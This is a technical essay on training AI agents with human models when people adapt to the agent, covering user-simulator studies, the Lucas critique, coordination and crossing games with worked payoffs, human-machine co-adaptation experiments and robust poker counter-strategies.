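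*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. Both groups brought the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. On a 0–100 scale of similarity to human users, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

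The simulators generally gave more information up front and complained less than people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15 percent for people. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. An assistant that trains with such simulated users gets little practice at drawing out missing information or calming someone down. The success rates need some caution because they come from an automatic check of the final database. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful.

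In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of simulator affects the assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model after further training on the human side of about 269,000 real conversations. Two other language models graded the assistant at the end of each simulated conversation, and their average grade was its reward.

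The researchers then paired the assistants with simulators they hadn't trained with, and recruited 283 people to try the assistants on writing tasks. In the table below, scores with simulators run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the assistant to the version from before this training, with ties taken into account.

| Assistant | With the role-player | With the simulator trained on human data | With a second such simulator, kept out of training | Preferred by people |
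|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator based on human data | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people saw no clear improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on human data, both to the original and to the one trained with the role-player (57.3 percent).

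The main cause of this result was probably that the role-player's cooperative, predictable replies gave the assistant too little experience of vague or reluctant users. If the assistant had mostly learned tricks for exploiting the role-player, it should have beaten the other assistants when paired with the role-player, but the table shows that it didn't. Suh and colleagues suggest that both narrow experience and simulator-specific behaviour contributed.

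Using a stronger language model as the role-player brought no significant further gain, but starting from a larger model did help when the researchers then trained it on human conversations. As in the argument for the optimal behaviour prior, general competence made the human data more useful, though it didn't replace the data here.

But human data from one setting may not help in another. In the customer-service comparison, UserLM-8B, a model trained on real users' turns, scored 62.0 for similarity, below many role-playing models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results of such specialised models to difficulty following complex role-playing instructions. Suh and colleagues expected the same problem with their own simulator, trained on open-ended chat.

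They also warn that any learned simulator becomes less reliable as training changes the assistant. The assistant may steer conversations towards topics or exchanges that the recordings don't cover, and then exploit the simulator's unrealistic replies. One safeguard is to start from part of a real conversation and simulate only the next few turns. But an assistant that sees only a turn or two ahead may never learn to ask a clarifying question, because the benefit comes later.

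Neither study tested people who changed over time. Participants in the writing study each had one conversation of at least five turns. They saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose which one to continue from, so they had little chance to form habits around either assistant. In the customer-service study, 451 people supplied three conversations for each of 165 tasks, an average of just over one conversation per person.

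Much of the related work has even less evidence from people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that the earlier UserRL project, which also trained assistants with simulated users, reported only a preliminary study with five participants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that training with its simulators produced better assistants, but it measured the improvement on a benchmark.

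### A perfect model of newcomers

Suppose better data removed all these errors, so that the model M matched newcomers exactly in every situation, including those that no recording contains. Then J(A, M) would equal J(A, H_0) for every agent A, where H_0 is the person's policy when they first meet the agent. The agent would have no errors left to exploit. In the invented kitchen, the model would ignore the dish as newcomers do, and the agent would learn to serve the soup itself and earn 160 points.

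If the agent laid out dishes anyway, the person might work out after a few games what they were for, and the dish plan would then earn 200. But an agent relying on the model of newcomers would still expect the plan to earn 120, so it would never try it. Likewise, a perfect model of how drivers first responded to the autonomous car would not have predicted that they would later yield less often.

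## What changes when the person responds to the agent

People adapt differently to different agents. Let H(A) be how a person plays over their time with agent A, starting from the newcomer's policy H_0 and including any changes along the way. If a cook learns to fill the dishes that one agent leaves by the pot, the same cook would have a different H(A) with an agent that serves the soup itself.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people respond to a machine's policy in a predictable way. Participants used a mouse or a touchscreen to keep a bar on a display as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own input and on a hidden input from the machine, which was minimising a different quantity. The machine adjusted itself differently in each of three experiments with 20 people each,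 and each time people's inputs ended up close to the best response that theory predicts. H(A) should be much harder to predict in a kitchen, because each side in these experiments only had to choose a number and people saw the effect at once.

### Forecast, result and missed gain

An agent trained against a fixed human model M comes with a forecast of its own reward, J(A, M). The team actually earns J(A, H(A)). The difference splits in two, much as the proxy's error did:

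J(A, M) − J(A, H(A)) = [J(A, M) − J(A, H_0)] + [J(A, H_0) − J(A, H(A))]

The first bracket is model error. The second is the effect of adaptation, which is positive if the person's changes lower the team's score and negative if they raise it.

Model error and the effect of adaptation can cancel each other out. The agent that learned the dish plan from a flawed clone forecast 200 points but earned 120 with a newcomer, a model error of 80. Once the person understands the plan and the team earns 200, the effect of adaptation is −80 and the total forecast error is zero. Someone who checked only that later game would conclude that the clone was a good model of people.

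People can also change their behaviour a lot without changing the team's score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* reports an Overcooked study in which people gradually took over a larger share of the deliveries from the agent, but team performance stayed about the same. The agent could do most of the work alone, which may have hidden any improvement in the people. A clone trained to imitate their early games would have been wrong about who delivers the soup, and researchers could not have detected the error from the score alone.

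Neither bracket shows what a different agent could have earned. That is the missed gain:

G(A) = max_A′ J(A′, H(A′)) − J(A, H(A))

Here A′ ranges over all the policies the agent could have followed, each paired with the person's response to it. The missed gain is never negative, and it can be large even when the forecast is perfect. For example, the agent that models newcomers perfectly but never tries the dish plan has zero in both brackets and still misses 40 points a game.

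Each of these quantities requires a different experiment. A test with newcomers measures the model error, and watching the same people over several sessions measures the effect of adaptation. Measuring the missed gain requires trying policies that the model predicted would do worse, for long enough that people respond to them.

### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into the same problem with models of whole economies. To compare possible government policies, they fitted a statistical model to past data and simulated each policy in it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such simulations could provide no useful information about what the policies would do.

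Leaving out random shocks, the models he criticised have the form

y_(t+1) = F(y_t, x_t, θ),

where y_t is the state of the economy in period t, x_t is what the government does, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, an economist changes x and leaves θ alone. But θ summarises how people decide what to buy, build and produce, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule by which the government chooses x. A change of rule now affects the economy both directly and through people's decisions. θ(λ) does the same job as H(A).

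Lucas distinguished this problem from ordinary estimation error. He was concerned with the difference between the true θ before a policy change and the true θ after it, which would remain even if economists had estimated the first perfectly. The two brackets above correspond to the same distinction.

One of his examples is the relation between inflation and output. In his model, a seller who sees the price of their own goods rise can't tell at first whether all prices are rising or customers want more of what they sell. So they produce a little more whenever prices rise faster than they expected:

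output − normal output = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation stays at 2 percent, output is higher in years of higher inflation. A government might conclude that permanent inflation of 5 percent would raise output by 3k, but the extra output would disappear once sellers expected 5 percent, because actual and expected inflation would be equal again.

In another example, the response makes a policy more effective than the fixed model predicts. Governments sometimes give firms a tax credit for buying equipment. Earlier estimates treated these credits as permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that comes and goes quickly could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one each time it is switched on. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, he calculated an effect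 about 4.5 times as large, though he thought it would be somewhat smaller if firms needed time to adjust.

These figures come from simplified models with assumed behaviour, so they show how large the error could be rather than its actual size. They also show that a model can have an excellent forecasting record and still rank policies wrongly. Similarly, a model trained to imitate a cook can predict the cook's actions well and still rank an agent's plans wrongly.

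Lucas's argument depends on people knowing the government's rule, as they do in his examples. If policy follows no pattern people can recognise, he expected them to learn about it only gradually and in ways economists couldn't predict. An agent whose habits are hard to read creates the same difficulty. H(A) should be easier to predict for an agent that always passes onions across the counter than for one that switches routes for reasons the cook can't see.

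*The AI Economist* (2021) applies the critique to reinforcement learning. It uses simulated workers instead of historical data. The workers learn to respond to the tax policies of a simulated government, while the government learns too. The paper describes the resulting training problem as highly unstable.

### A better convention that goes unused

Suppose that in each round of Counter Circuit, the agent and the person each either pass onions across the counter or carry them around it. The team earns 10 points if both pass, 6 if both carry, and nothing if their actions differ. At first, 70 percent of people carry and 30 percent pass. The agent must commit to one action for the whole session of 20 rounds. The numbers are invented.

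If people never switch, an agent that passes earns 0.3 × 10 × 20 = 60 points on average, and an agent that carries earns 0.7 × 6 × 20 = 84. An agent with a perfect model of newcomers therefore chooses to carry.

Now let people respond. A person's adaptability is the probability that they drop their own way of doing the task for the agent's after a mismatch. If adaptability is q and the agent never changes its action, a person who starts out mismatched spends

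20 − [1 − (1 − q)^20] / q

rounds in step with the agent on average. For q = 0.5 this is almost exactly 18. The agent that passes gains 0.7 × 10 × 18 = 126 points from people who switch, while the agent that carries gains only 0.3 × 6 × 18 ≈ 32.

| The agent commits to | Total if people never switch | Total with adaptability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 60 | 186 |
| Carrying | 84 | 116 |

The agent chose to carry, which was forecast to earn 84 points, and earned 116. The model error was zero, and the person's adaptation added about 32 points. The result beat the forecast, but the agent missed a gain of 70 points.

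Even a little adaptability can change the right choice. Over 20 rounds, passing becomes better once q reaches just under 3 percent. With q = 0.5, passing is already slightly ahead in a two-round session, by 9.5 points to 9.3. People may take up a familiar method more readily than an unfamiliar one, but even if they switched to carrying with probability 0.5, passing would still be better as long as they switched to passing with a probability of about 6 percent or more.

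This calculation assumes that people can tell what the agent is doing and that the agent keeps doing it. A designer also has to accept a worse start, since passing earns an average of 3 points in the first round, compared with 4.2 for carrying. An agent that stopped passing after a few bad rounds would lose points early and gain little from it.

In one experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, a machine found this kind of gain with real people. The machine's input was a multiple of the person's input. It tried two slightly different multiples in a pair of trials, let the person respond to each, and compared its own costs. It then moved the multiple in the direction that lowered its cost. This amounts to searching for a policy that does well on J(A, H(A)), and it didn't require information about the person's goals. By the end, the machine's costs had clearly moved towards the lowest it could have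 had and were not significantly different from that minimum, though with 20 participants this doesn't prove they were equal. The person's costs had risen because the person and the machine had different goals.

### When a person's learning cannot hurt

In a common-payoff game, a person who truly improves against an unchanging, memoryless agent cannot lower the team's reward. A memoryless agent chooses its actions based only on the current situation. To the person, this unchanging agent is part of the kitchen, as the clone was to the agent in training. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the same observation to train a group of agents one at a time.

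Let Q(s, h) be the total reward the team can expect from situation s onwards if the person takes action h now and then returns to their old policy. Suppose the person changes their policy only where the new action has a Q at least as high as the old policy would give. Following the new policy for one step can't lower the expected total. Following it for a second step can't either, whatever situation the first step led to, and the same is true of every later step. The new policy's expected total is therefore at least as high as the old one's. In a common-payoff game, the agent receives the same reward as the person, so its expected total doesn't fall either.

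For such a person, J(A, H(A)) is therefore at least J(A, H_0), so the second bracket can't be positive. If the model of newcomers is accurate, its forecast is a minimum. The agent that carried onions could then score more than 84 points but not fewer.

*Multi-Agent Coordination via Multi-Level Communication* (2022) states that a team's joint policy keeps improving if one agent at a time updates with a cautious algorithm while the others stay fixed. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for agents that update in turn, and shows that these updates approach Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies from which no agent can gain by changing alone. Both cooks carrying onions is a Nash equilibrium because either would lose 6 points a round if they alone switched to passing. Two partners who make only safe improvements can therefore stay there forever, earning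 6 points a round when they could earn 10.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, come to a much more pessimistic conclusion. They define a gap between how a system performs on historical data and how it performs once others have responded to it, which corresponds to the second bracket. They then ask how a small change in the system's policy affects its real performance:

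total effect = effect with everyone else held fixed + effect through other people's responses

Training with a fixed human model accounts for only the first term. The researchers prove that if the second term is negative and large enough, further training makes the real result worse even as the training score rises. They call this the self-undermining property.

The proof assumes that other people's responses harm the system. This is plausible in the example of competing restaurant-booking programs, but the assumption fails for a partner who shares the agent's reward and already plays a best response. That partner's policy earns the highest reward possible with the agent, so adjusting it slightly has almost no effect, and the second term is zero. With such a partner, the missed gain comes from large changes, like moving from carrying to passing.

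### How adaptation can lower the reward

Real people don't always improve when they adapt, and the agent may be changing too. Adaptation can then lower the team's score, even when the person and the agent share a goal.

People can abandon a good method because of bad luck. Suppose the agent always passes, and passing together now scores 10 points in four rounds out of five and, through bad luck, nothing in the fifth, for an average of 8. Someone who stops passing after one bad round scores nothing from then on, because the agent keeps passing. More experience might have shown them that passing was better, but they stopped getting that experience when they switched. The algorithms above avoid this only in theory, where each learner knows exactly how much a change will gain or lose.

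People can also lose skills that the agent makes unnecessary. Trivedi and colleagues collect examples from everyday technology, including a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps of their surroundings. The team's score needn't fall while the agent is working, but the loss appears when the agent fails and the person has to take over. If the person cares about saving effort and the reward doesn't count it, the person and the agent no longer have quite the same goal.

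A sensible new habit can also take the agent into situations it never learned to handle. A cook who notices that the pots are always short of onions might start leaving spare ones on the counter. This would help a competent partner, but an agent that has never seen onions there may freeze, like the demonstration agents that stood in corners when someone left plates around. The habit is not an improvement with this agent, but the cook can't know that before trying it. If they don't connect the agent's behaviour with the onions, they may never stop leaving them out.

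In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), participants who played Overcooked with AI agents complained that some were illogical and inconsistent. The researchers suspect that people behaved in ways that weren't in those agents' training data. This wouldn't establish that people had changed during the game, since a newcomer's behaviour can also be missing from the data. By contrast, one participant reported that when they began putting onions back on the table to save time, an agent trained on a wider range of partners did the same.

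The remaining problem is that both partners may adjust at once. Suppose that in each round in the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent and the person each choose a direction, and they get in each other's way unless they choose the same one. The agent copies the person's direction from the previous round. If people's habits are fixed, this is an excellent policy. The forecast is one mismatch in the first round and none after that, because the agent then goes the same way as the person.

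But suppose this person is considerate and also switches after a mismatch, with probability 0.9. The agent reverses, the person usually reverses too, and they are mismatched again. They get past each other only when the person doesn't switch, which has a probability of 0.1 each time. The expected number of mismatched rounds is 1/0.1 = 10 in an open-ended session, or about 8.8 if play stops after 20 rounds. If the agent kept its direction instead, the expected number would be 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

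Which agent is better depends on the person's adaptability, q. The copying agent averages 1/(1 − q) mismatched rounds and the agent that stays put averages 1/q, so copying is better when q is below 0.5 and staying put is better when q is above 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin after each mismatch would average two mismatched rounds with anyone. This is worse than choosing the right agent for a partner whose adaptability is known, but it protects against a long standoff.

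This breakdown is consistent with the argument about true improvement. The copying policy never changes, but it has a memory, so the agent's last direction doesn't reliably predict its next one. The person's best response to a copier is to keep going the same way. A person who switches is responding to the agent's previous move rather than to its policy, and the agent makes the same mistake about the person.

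*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the term miscoordination for a failure between agents with the same goal, and lists feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other among the dangers. *NestRL* similarly warns that an agent that treats a person's behaviour as fixed may cause that behaviour to change further, and that the two may drift or go back and forth without settling on a convention. It also cites a theoretical result by Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner.

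Adjusting at the same time can be harmless. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) proves that players with identical rewards can all update at once and still improve, provided that each update is small enough. Updates must be smaller when there are more players or when later rewards count for more. A cook who reverses direction after a single collision is making a large update, and so is the agent that copies them. Taking turns would solve the problem in the ring immediately, since the agent could match the person's direction while the person kept it unchanged. *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* (2025) studies an arrangement in which one side finishes adjusting and then signals the other to begin, but people and agents in a kitchen rarely have such a signal.

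A person can also end the standoff by noticing what the agent does. In the first experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine repeatedly adjusted its input to improve its own outcome, at seven speeds. At the fastest speed, its rule amounted to copying the person's latest input. People moved to the input that was best for them given that the machine would follow, rather than chasing it back and forth, and did better than they had with a slow machine. A cook who recognised a copying agent could likewise keep to one direction, and would be out of step with it for only one round.

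## When the person's goals differ from the agent's

A cook who learns an agent's habits normally wants to serve the same soup as the agent. But a driver who meets an automated car at a junction may want to get through first. In that case, learning the car's habits helps the driver and can leave the car worse off.

### A car that always gives way

Suppose an automated car (the agent) and a driver reach a narrow crossing at the same moment. Each either goes or yields. The payoffs are invented, with the agent's first in each cell:

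| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes | −10, −10 | 3, 0 |
| Agent yields | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

In the recordings, people go 30 percent of the time. An agent with this fixed human model compares its two options:

going: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 3 = −0.9

yielding: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

So the agent yields at every encounter and expects 0.7, which is right at first. But drivers notice that it always yields, so they can earn 3 by going and only 1 by yielding. Once they always go, the agent gets 0.

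The model error here is zero, and the effect of adaptation is the whole 0.7. The driver's average has risen from 1.6 to 3, but in this game the driver's improvement doesn't have to benefit the agent. The loss is also gradual. If the share of drivers who go rises steadily from 30 to 100 percent over 20 encounters, the agent earns about 7 points in total instead of the 14 it expected.

Refitting the model would correct the forecast without changing what happens. The new model would predict that drivers always go, and the best response to that is still to yield.

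An agent that always went could do better once drivers knew it would. Their best reply would be to yield, and the agent would earn 3 per encounter. But to teach drivers this, it would have to crash into some of them. If the share of drivers who go fell steadily from 30 percent to zero over 20 encounters, the agent would average 1.05 points per encounter and have about three crashes. That looks worthwhile here because the invented payoff for a crash is only −10, so the result is a poor guide to programming a real car.

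The agent doesn't need to go every time to make yielding the driver's better choice. If it goes with probability g, the driver gets an average of 3 − 13g from going and 1 − g from yielding, so yielding is better once g exceeds one in six. An agent that went one time in five would earn an average of 1.4 from drivers who had learned to yield. With newcomers it would earn only 0.38 and crash in 6 percent of encounters, so a planner using the fixed human model would reject this policy. Drivers would also need many encounters, or a warning, to learn that they should yield to a car that usually yields to them.

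### Whether people exploit cooperative machines

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat cooperative AI agents and cooperative humans. According to the summary in NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy*, the researchers ran nine experiments using four classic cooperation games and a new one on reciprocity. People expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated less with it, and only when this served their own interests, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI.

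A later study, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), tested whether this holds outside Western countries. The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 from the earlier American data. Each person played one game, once, with either a human or an AI agent. The researchers told those who played with the AI that its developers wanted it to reason much as people do.

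In one of the two games, the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Letting the second player decide earns the first player more on average only if the second player shares more than 43 percent of the time. The second player knows that the first has trusted them, so taking the 100 means exploiting a partner who has already cooperated. Doing so earns the second player an extra 30 points, worth ¥60 in Japan and about 60 cents in the United States.

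The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Each does better by defecting when they expect the other to cooperate, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The Americans cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with humans. People in Japan cooperated with both at about the same rate, and felt much the same about exploiting either. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that people in Japan would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less than Americans would.

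These people each played only once, so they had no chance to learn an agent's policy. The American results are therefore better classed as model error than as adaptation. A designer who records people driving among people may find that 30 percent go, while newcomers who know that the other car is automated go half the time from the first encounter. The agent that always yields would then start at 0.5 instead of 0.7. The same recordings might be a better guide to newcomers in Japan than in the United States.

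The 2025 paper also treats a traffic encounter as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cars approach a stretch of road narrowed by a broken-down truck. There is room for both if they slow down, but a driver who expects the other to slow down can push through. If both push, both have to brake and lose time. The conflict is milder than in the crossing game, where two drivers who both go will crash. The agent also has less leverage, because a driver loses nothing by pushing when the other car pushes too.

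Ophelia Deroy, senior author on the 2021 study, suggested in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people might refuse to let autonomous cars into traffic, leaving them to form their own jams at the side. Her conjecture is based on economic games. The simulated-road experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, in which drivers came to yield less often, is closer to driving. But that car's goal was to slow people down, so the experiment shows people learning to resist an aggressive car, which isn't quite the same as learning to take advantage of a cautious one.

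### Three machines that adapt to people

The experiments by Chasnov and colleagues with the bar on the screen offer a more exact test, because the researchers chose both sides' goals. Let h be the person's input and m the machine's. The bar's height depended on

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125,

while the machine tried to minimise

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm.

The person's ideal inputs are h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, where c_H is zero, while the machine's are h = 0 and m = 0. Neither side controls the other's input, so the outcome depends on how each responds to the other.

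The table gives four outcomes that theory predicts for different kinds of behaviour. The costs follow from the two formulas and are not measurements.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input is the best reply to the other, held fixed | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| The person allows for a machine that copies them | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly anticipates how the other reacts | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
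| The machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The top row is the game's Nash equilibrium. The second row is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, which means the person chooses an input knowing how the machine will respond.

**Moving downhill.** In one experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which means repeatedly changing its input in the direction that lowers its cost. Sixty times a second it applied

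m ← m − α(m − h).

The number α sets how quickly the machine adapts to the person. At α = 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and at α = 1 it copied the person's latest input. Each participant completed two 40-second trials at each of the seven speeds, in random order. The program randomly swapped left and right between trials so that people couldn't memorise a good position.

At the slowest speed, people's inputs differed significantly from 0.2 but not from −0.2. At the fastest, the reverse was true. The shift makes sense if we substitute m = h into the person's cost, which becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096 and is lowest at h = 0.2.

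People didn't need to know the rule to find this point. When the machine reacts faster than a person can judge the bar, the bar already includes the machine's reaction, so trial and error leads to 0.2. Someone who treated the machine's current input as fixed, and moved downhill on that basis, would end up at −0.2 at every speed above zero. They would do worse because they were, in effect, using a fixed model of the machine.

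**Refitting and best-responding.** In another experiment, the machine estimated how the person reacts to it and chose its best reply to that estimate. It began with the rule m = h. For the next trial it added a small constant to the rule, and compared the person's inputs in the two trials:

L_H = (change in h) / (change in m).

It then switched to the rule m = L_M·h, where L_M = (1 − 2L_H)/(1 − L_H) is the best reply if the person keeps reacting as measured. It repeated this over ten pairs of trials.

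The outcome became better for the person and worse for the machine. Suppose the person always makes the best reply. The machine starts with a cost of 0.020 and measures L_H = −0.2. If the person kept reacting that way, the new rule, m = 1.17h, would lower the machine's cost to 0.0195. But −0.2 describes how the person reacts to a machine that copies them. Under the steeper rule, the person's best input rises from 0.2 to 0.244, and the machine's cost rises to 0.0305. The machine then measures the person's new reactions, makes the same kind of forecast again, and continues towards the outcome in the third row of the table, where its cost is more than twice the starting value.

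The slopes of both sides' policies moved significantly from their starting values and ended up not significantly different from the predicted ones. The inputs also moved, but ended significantly short of the prediction. The researchers therefore describe the shift as significant in the policies but not in the inputs.

**Measuring its own results.** The remaining experiment is the one in which the machine compared its own costs under two slightly different multiples of the person's input. After each pair of 20-second trials, it adjusted L, the slope of its rule m = L·h:

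L ← L − 2 × (change in the machine's cost) / (change in L).

This estimate includes the person's response, which the refitting machine had left out. The machine needs a slope of 5/11, or about 0.45. With that rule, the terms in the person's cost that are proportional to h cancel, so the person's best input is zero. The machine's input is then zero too, which is its optimum. The person is doing the best they can given the rule, but in theory their cost has risen from 0.080 to 0.096.

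After ten rounds, people's inputs had shifted significantly from the starting point and did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum. The slope had also moved significantly, but still differed significantly from 5/11. The evidence that the machine reached its optimum is a little weak. The P values for the remaining differences in inputs were 0.06 and 0.07, and the published t values and effect sizes fit about ten observations, although the paper reports 20 participants. With 20 people, an effect size of 0.7 would give a t value of about 3 instead of the reported 2.1, and the difference would be significant. The evidence that the machine moved people's inputs most of the way to its optimum is much stronger.

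The researchers repeated this experiment with a different starting rule and with nine different optima for the machine. They also repeated all three experiments with differently shaped cost functions, again with 20 people per experiment, and the outcomes moved in the predicted directions.

The participants saw only the bar, for 10 to 14 minutes in all, and could not know the machine's goal. A driver or a colleague might not be at that disadvantage. Someone who understood how the machine learned could have pushed back by choosing inputs that made its preferred changes look worse for its goal. This would have lengthened their own bar for a while, and the instructions did not encourage it. Chasnov and colleagues note that each side could in theory keep adjusting to anticipate the other indefinitely, but they saw no sign of that. They also suggest that machines able to lead people in this way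 may need limits when their goals conflict with people's.

### What people can see

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked whether these outcomes depend on what the person sees. The machine again used gradient descent, now at five speeds. In most versions of the game, the size of a circle showed people their current cost, much like the bar. The researchers tested this display with 30 people in each of three versions, in which the person and the machine each controlled one or two numbers.

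As before, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium with slow machines, and with fast machines they ended up near the outcome that favours a person who leads.

Another 30 people played the version with two numbers on each side, using a display that had a seven-by-seven grid of dots around the cursor, shaded to show what their cost would be at nearby positions. Their choices shifted towards the Nash equilibrium, and at an intermediate speed their costs rose despite the extra information.

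The dots showed the cost of moving if the machine's input stayed where it was. A fast machine changed its input as soon as the person moved, so a position that looked light could turn dark by the time the person reached it. Isa and colleagues think people relied on the dots when they couldn't anticipate the machine, and paid more attention to the colour under the cursor when it reacted quickly. If so, the dots led some people to act as if the machine's input were fixed. The study compared separate groups of 30 and didn't track where people were looking, so this explanation is still a guess.

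*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), another study from the same research group, used a machine that had the same goal as the person but no information about what that goal was. The study gave both sides the cost ½h² + ½m² but showed it only to the person.

In each round, the machine first held its input constant and then used a rule that reacted to the person's input. Suppose the machine's input, m, starts at 0.4. While m is constant, the person's best input, h, is zero. The machine then plays m = h + 0.4, and the person can lower the shared cost by choosing h = −0.2, which reduces m to 0.2. The machine uses 0.2 as its new constant. Each round halves the distance between m and the optimum, and the machine doesn't need to estimate the person's cost function.

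The machine's estimates quickly approached the optimum in a test with 80 people, ten for each of eight starting points, and in three versions with more inputs, each with 20 people. This shows that a machine can use people's responses to its policy to find what suits them, though it doesn't replicate the experiments with conflicting goals. In all these studies the researchers told people what to minimise. The things a driver wants to avoid, such as being late, scared or annoyed, are harder to write down, and the driver may weigh them differently from day to day.

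### A hedge from poker

Poker programs face a version of the same problem, because they give up the protection of minimax play when they try to exploit a model of their opponent. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise responds to the agent as well as possible.

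In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best response is whatever leaves the agent with the least. The agent therefore chooses the policy

A_p = argmax_A [p · J(A, M) + (1 − p) · min_H J(A, H)].

At p = 1 this is the ordinary best response to the model. At p = 0 it is the minimax policy, which has the best guaranteed result.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The model predicts that the person will play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

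| Probability p | The agent plays | Average if the model is right | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move equally often | 0 | 0 |
| From 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle policy has expected winnings a third lower than always playing paper, but its greatest possible loss is two thirds smaller.

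p can also stand for the share of rounds before the opponent adapts. In a session of 20 rounds, exploiting the model is worthwhile only if the opponent takes at least 14 rounds to change. If they change after exactly 14, the middle policy wins at least 14 × 0.17 points and loses at most 6 × 0.33, so it ends slightly ahead. The agent that always plays paper could lose 2.5 points overall.

No policy that is at least as safe as the middle policy against the worst opponent can do better against the model. A policy that did would have a higher weighted sum, so the agent would have chosen it. With the middle policy, the agent also gets at least the worst-case payoff against any opponent, including one who adapts in a way nobody foresaw, because an opponent who departs from the best response in a zero-sum game can only help the agent.

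In the crossing game, the driver's best response isn't necessarily the worst one for the agent. If the agent plans for the worst, it assumes that the driver might go even when a crash is certain, so it yields for every value of p. This guarantees a score of at least 0, but the agent also got 0 when drivers learned to take advantage of it.

The designer could instead assume that the free part of the driver's behaviour serves the driver's own interests. With p = 0.5, this gives at least two consistent answers. If the agent always yields, a free driver goes, and yielding is the agent's best choice. If the agent always goes, a free driver yields, so only 15 percent of drivers go and the agent's expected score is 1.05 points. In a zero-sum game, it wouldn't matter which consistent answer each side had in mind, because every combination gives the same result. Here, an agent that has settled on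 going may meet a driver who has also settled on going, and they crash.

Planning for the worst does more harm in a kitchen. In the invented onion game, where passing together earns 10 points and carrying together earns 6, the worst partner always does the opposite of the agent. For any p below about 0.89, the hedged agent passes at random three times out of eight, and the team averages 3.75 points a round whatever the person does. Unpredictability protects a poker player, but here it leaves the person with nothing to learn. A person who got used to an agent that always passes could earn 10 points a round with it.

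## Refitting the model to the person's new behaviour

The most direct way to deal with people who change is to record them again. The developer deploys the agent, records people working with it, refits the human model to the new recordings and trains a new agent against that model. The developer then repeats the cycle with the new agent. Carroll and colleagues suggested this for their Overcooked clones.

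Let A_k be the agent in round k of this loop. People who work with it follow H(A_k), so with enough recordings the next model is M_(k+1) = H(A_k), and the next agent is

A_(k+1) = argmax_A J(A, M_(k+1)).

The model describes how people behaved with the old agent, but they will respond to the new one with H(A_(k+1)). The model will predict their behaviour with the new agent accurately only if they treat both agents alike.

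### What new recordings repair

The loop resembles data aggregation, a method for training clones that act in an expert's place. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) developed it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* because a clone's small mistake can put it in a situation the expert never reached, where it makes more mistakes. If a clone errs with probability p in the expert's own situations, it can make up to T²p mistakes on average over T steps. With p = 0.001 and 400 steps, that is up to 160 mistakes, compared with 0.4 if the clone always stayed in familiar situations.

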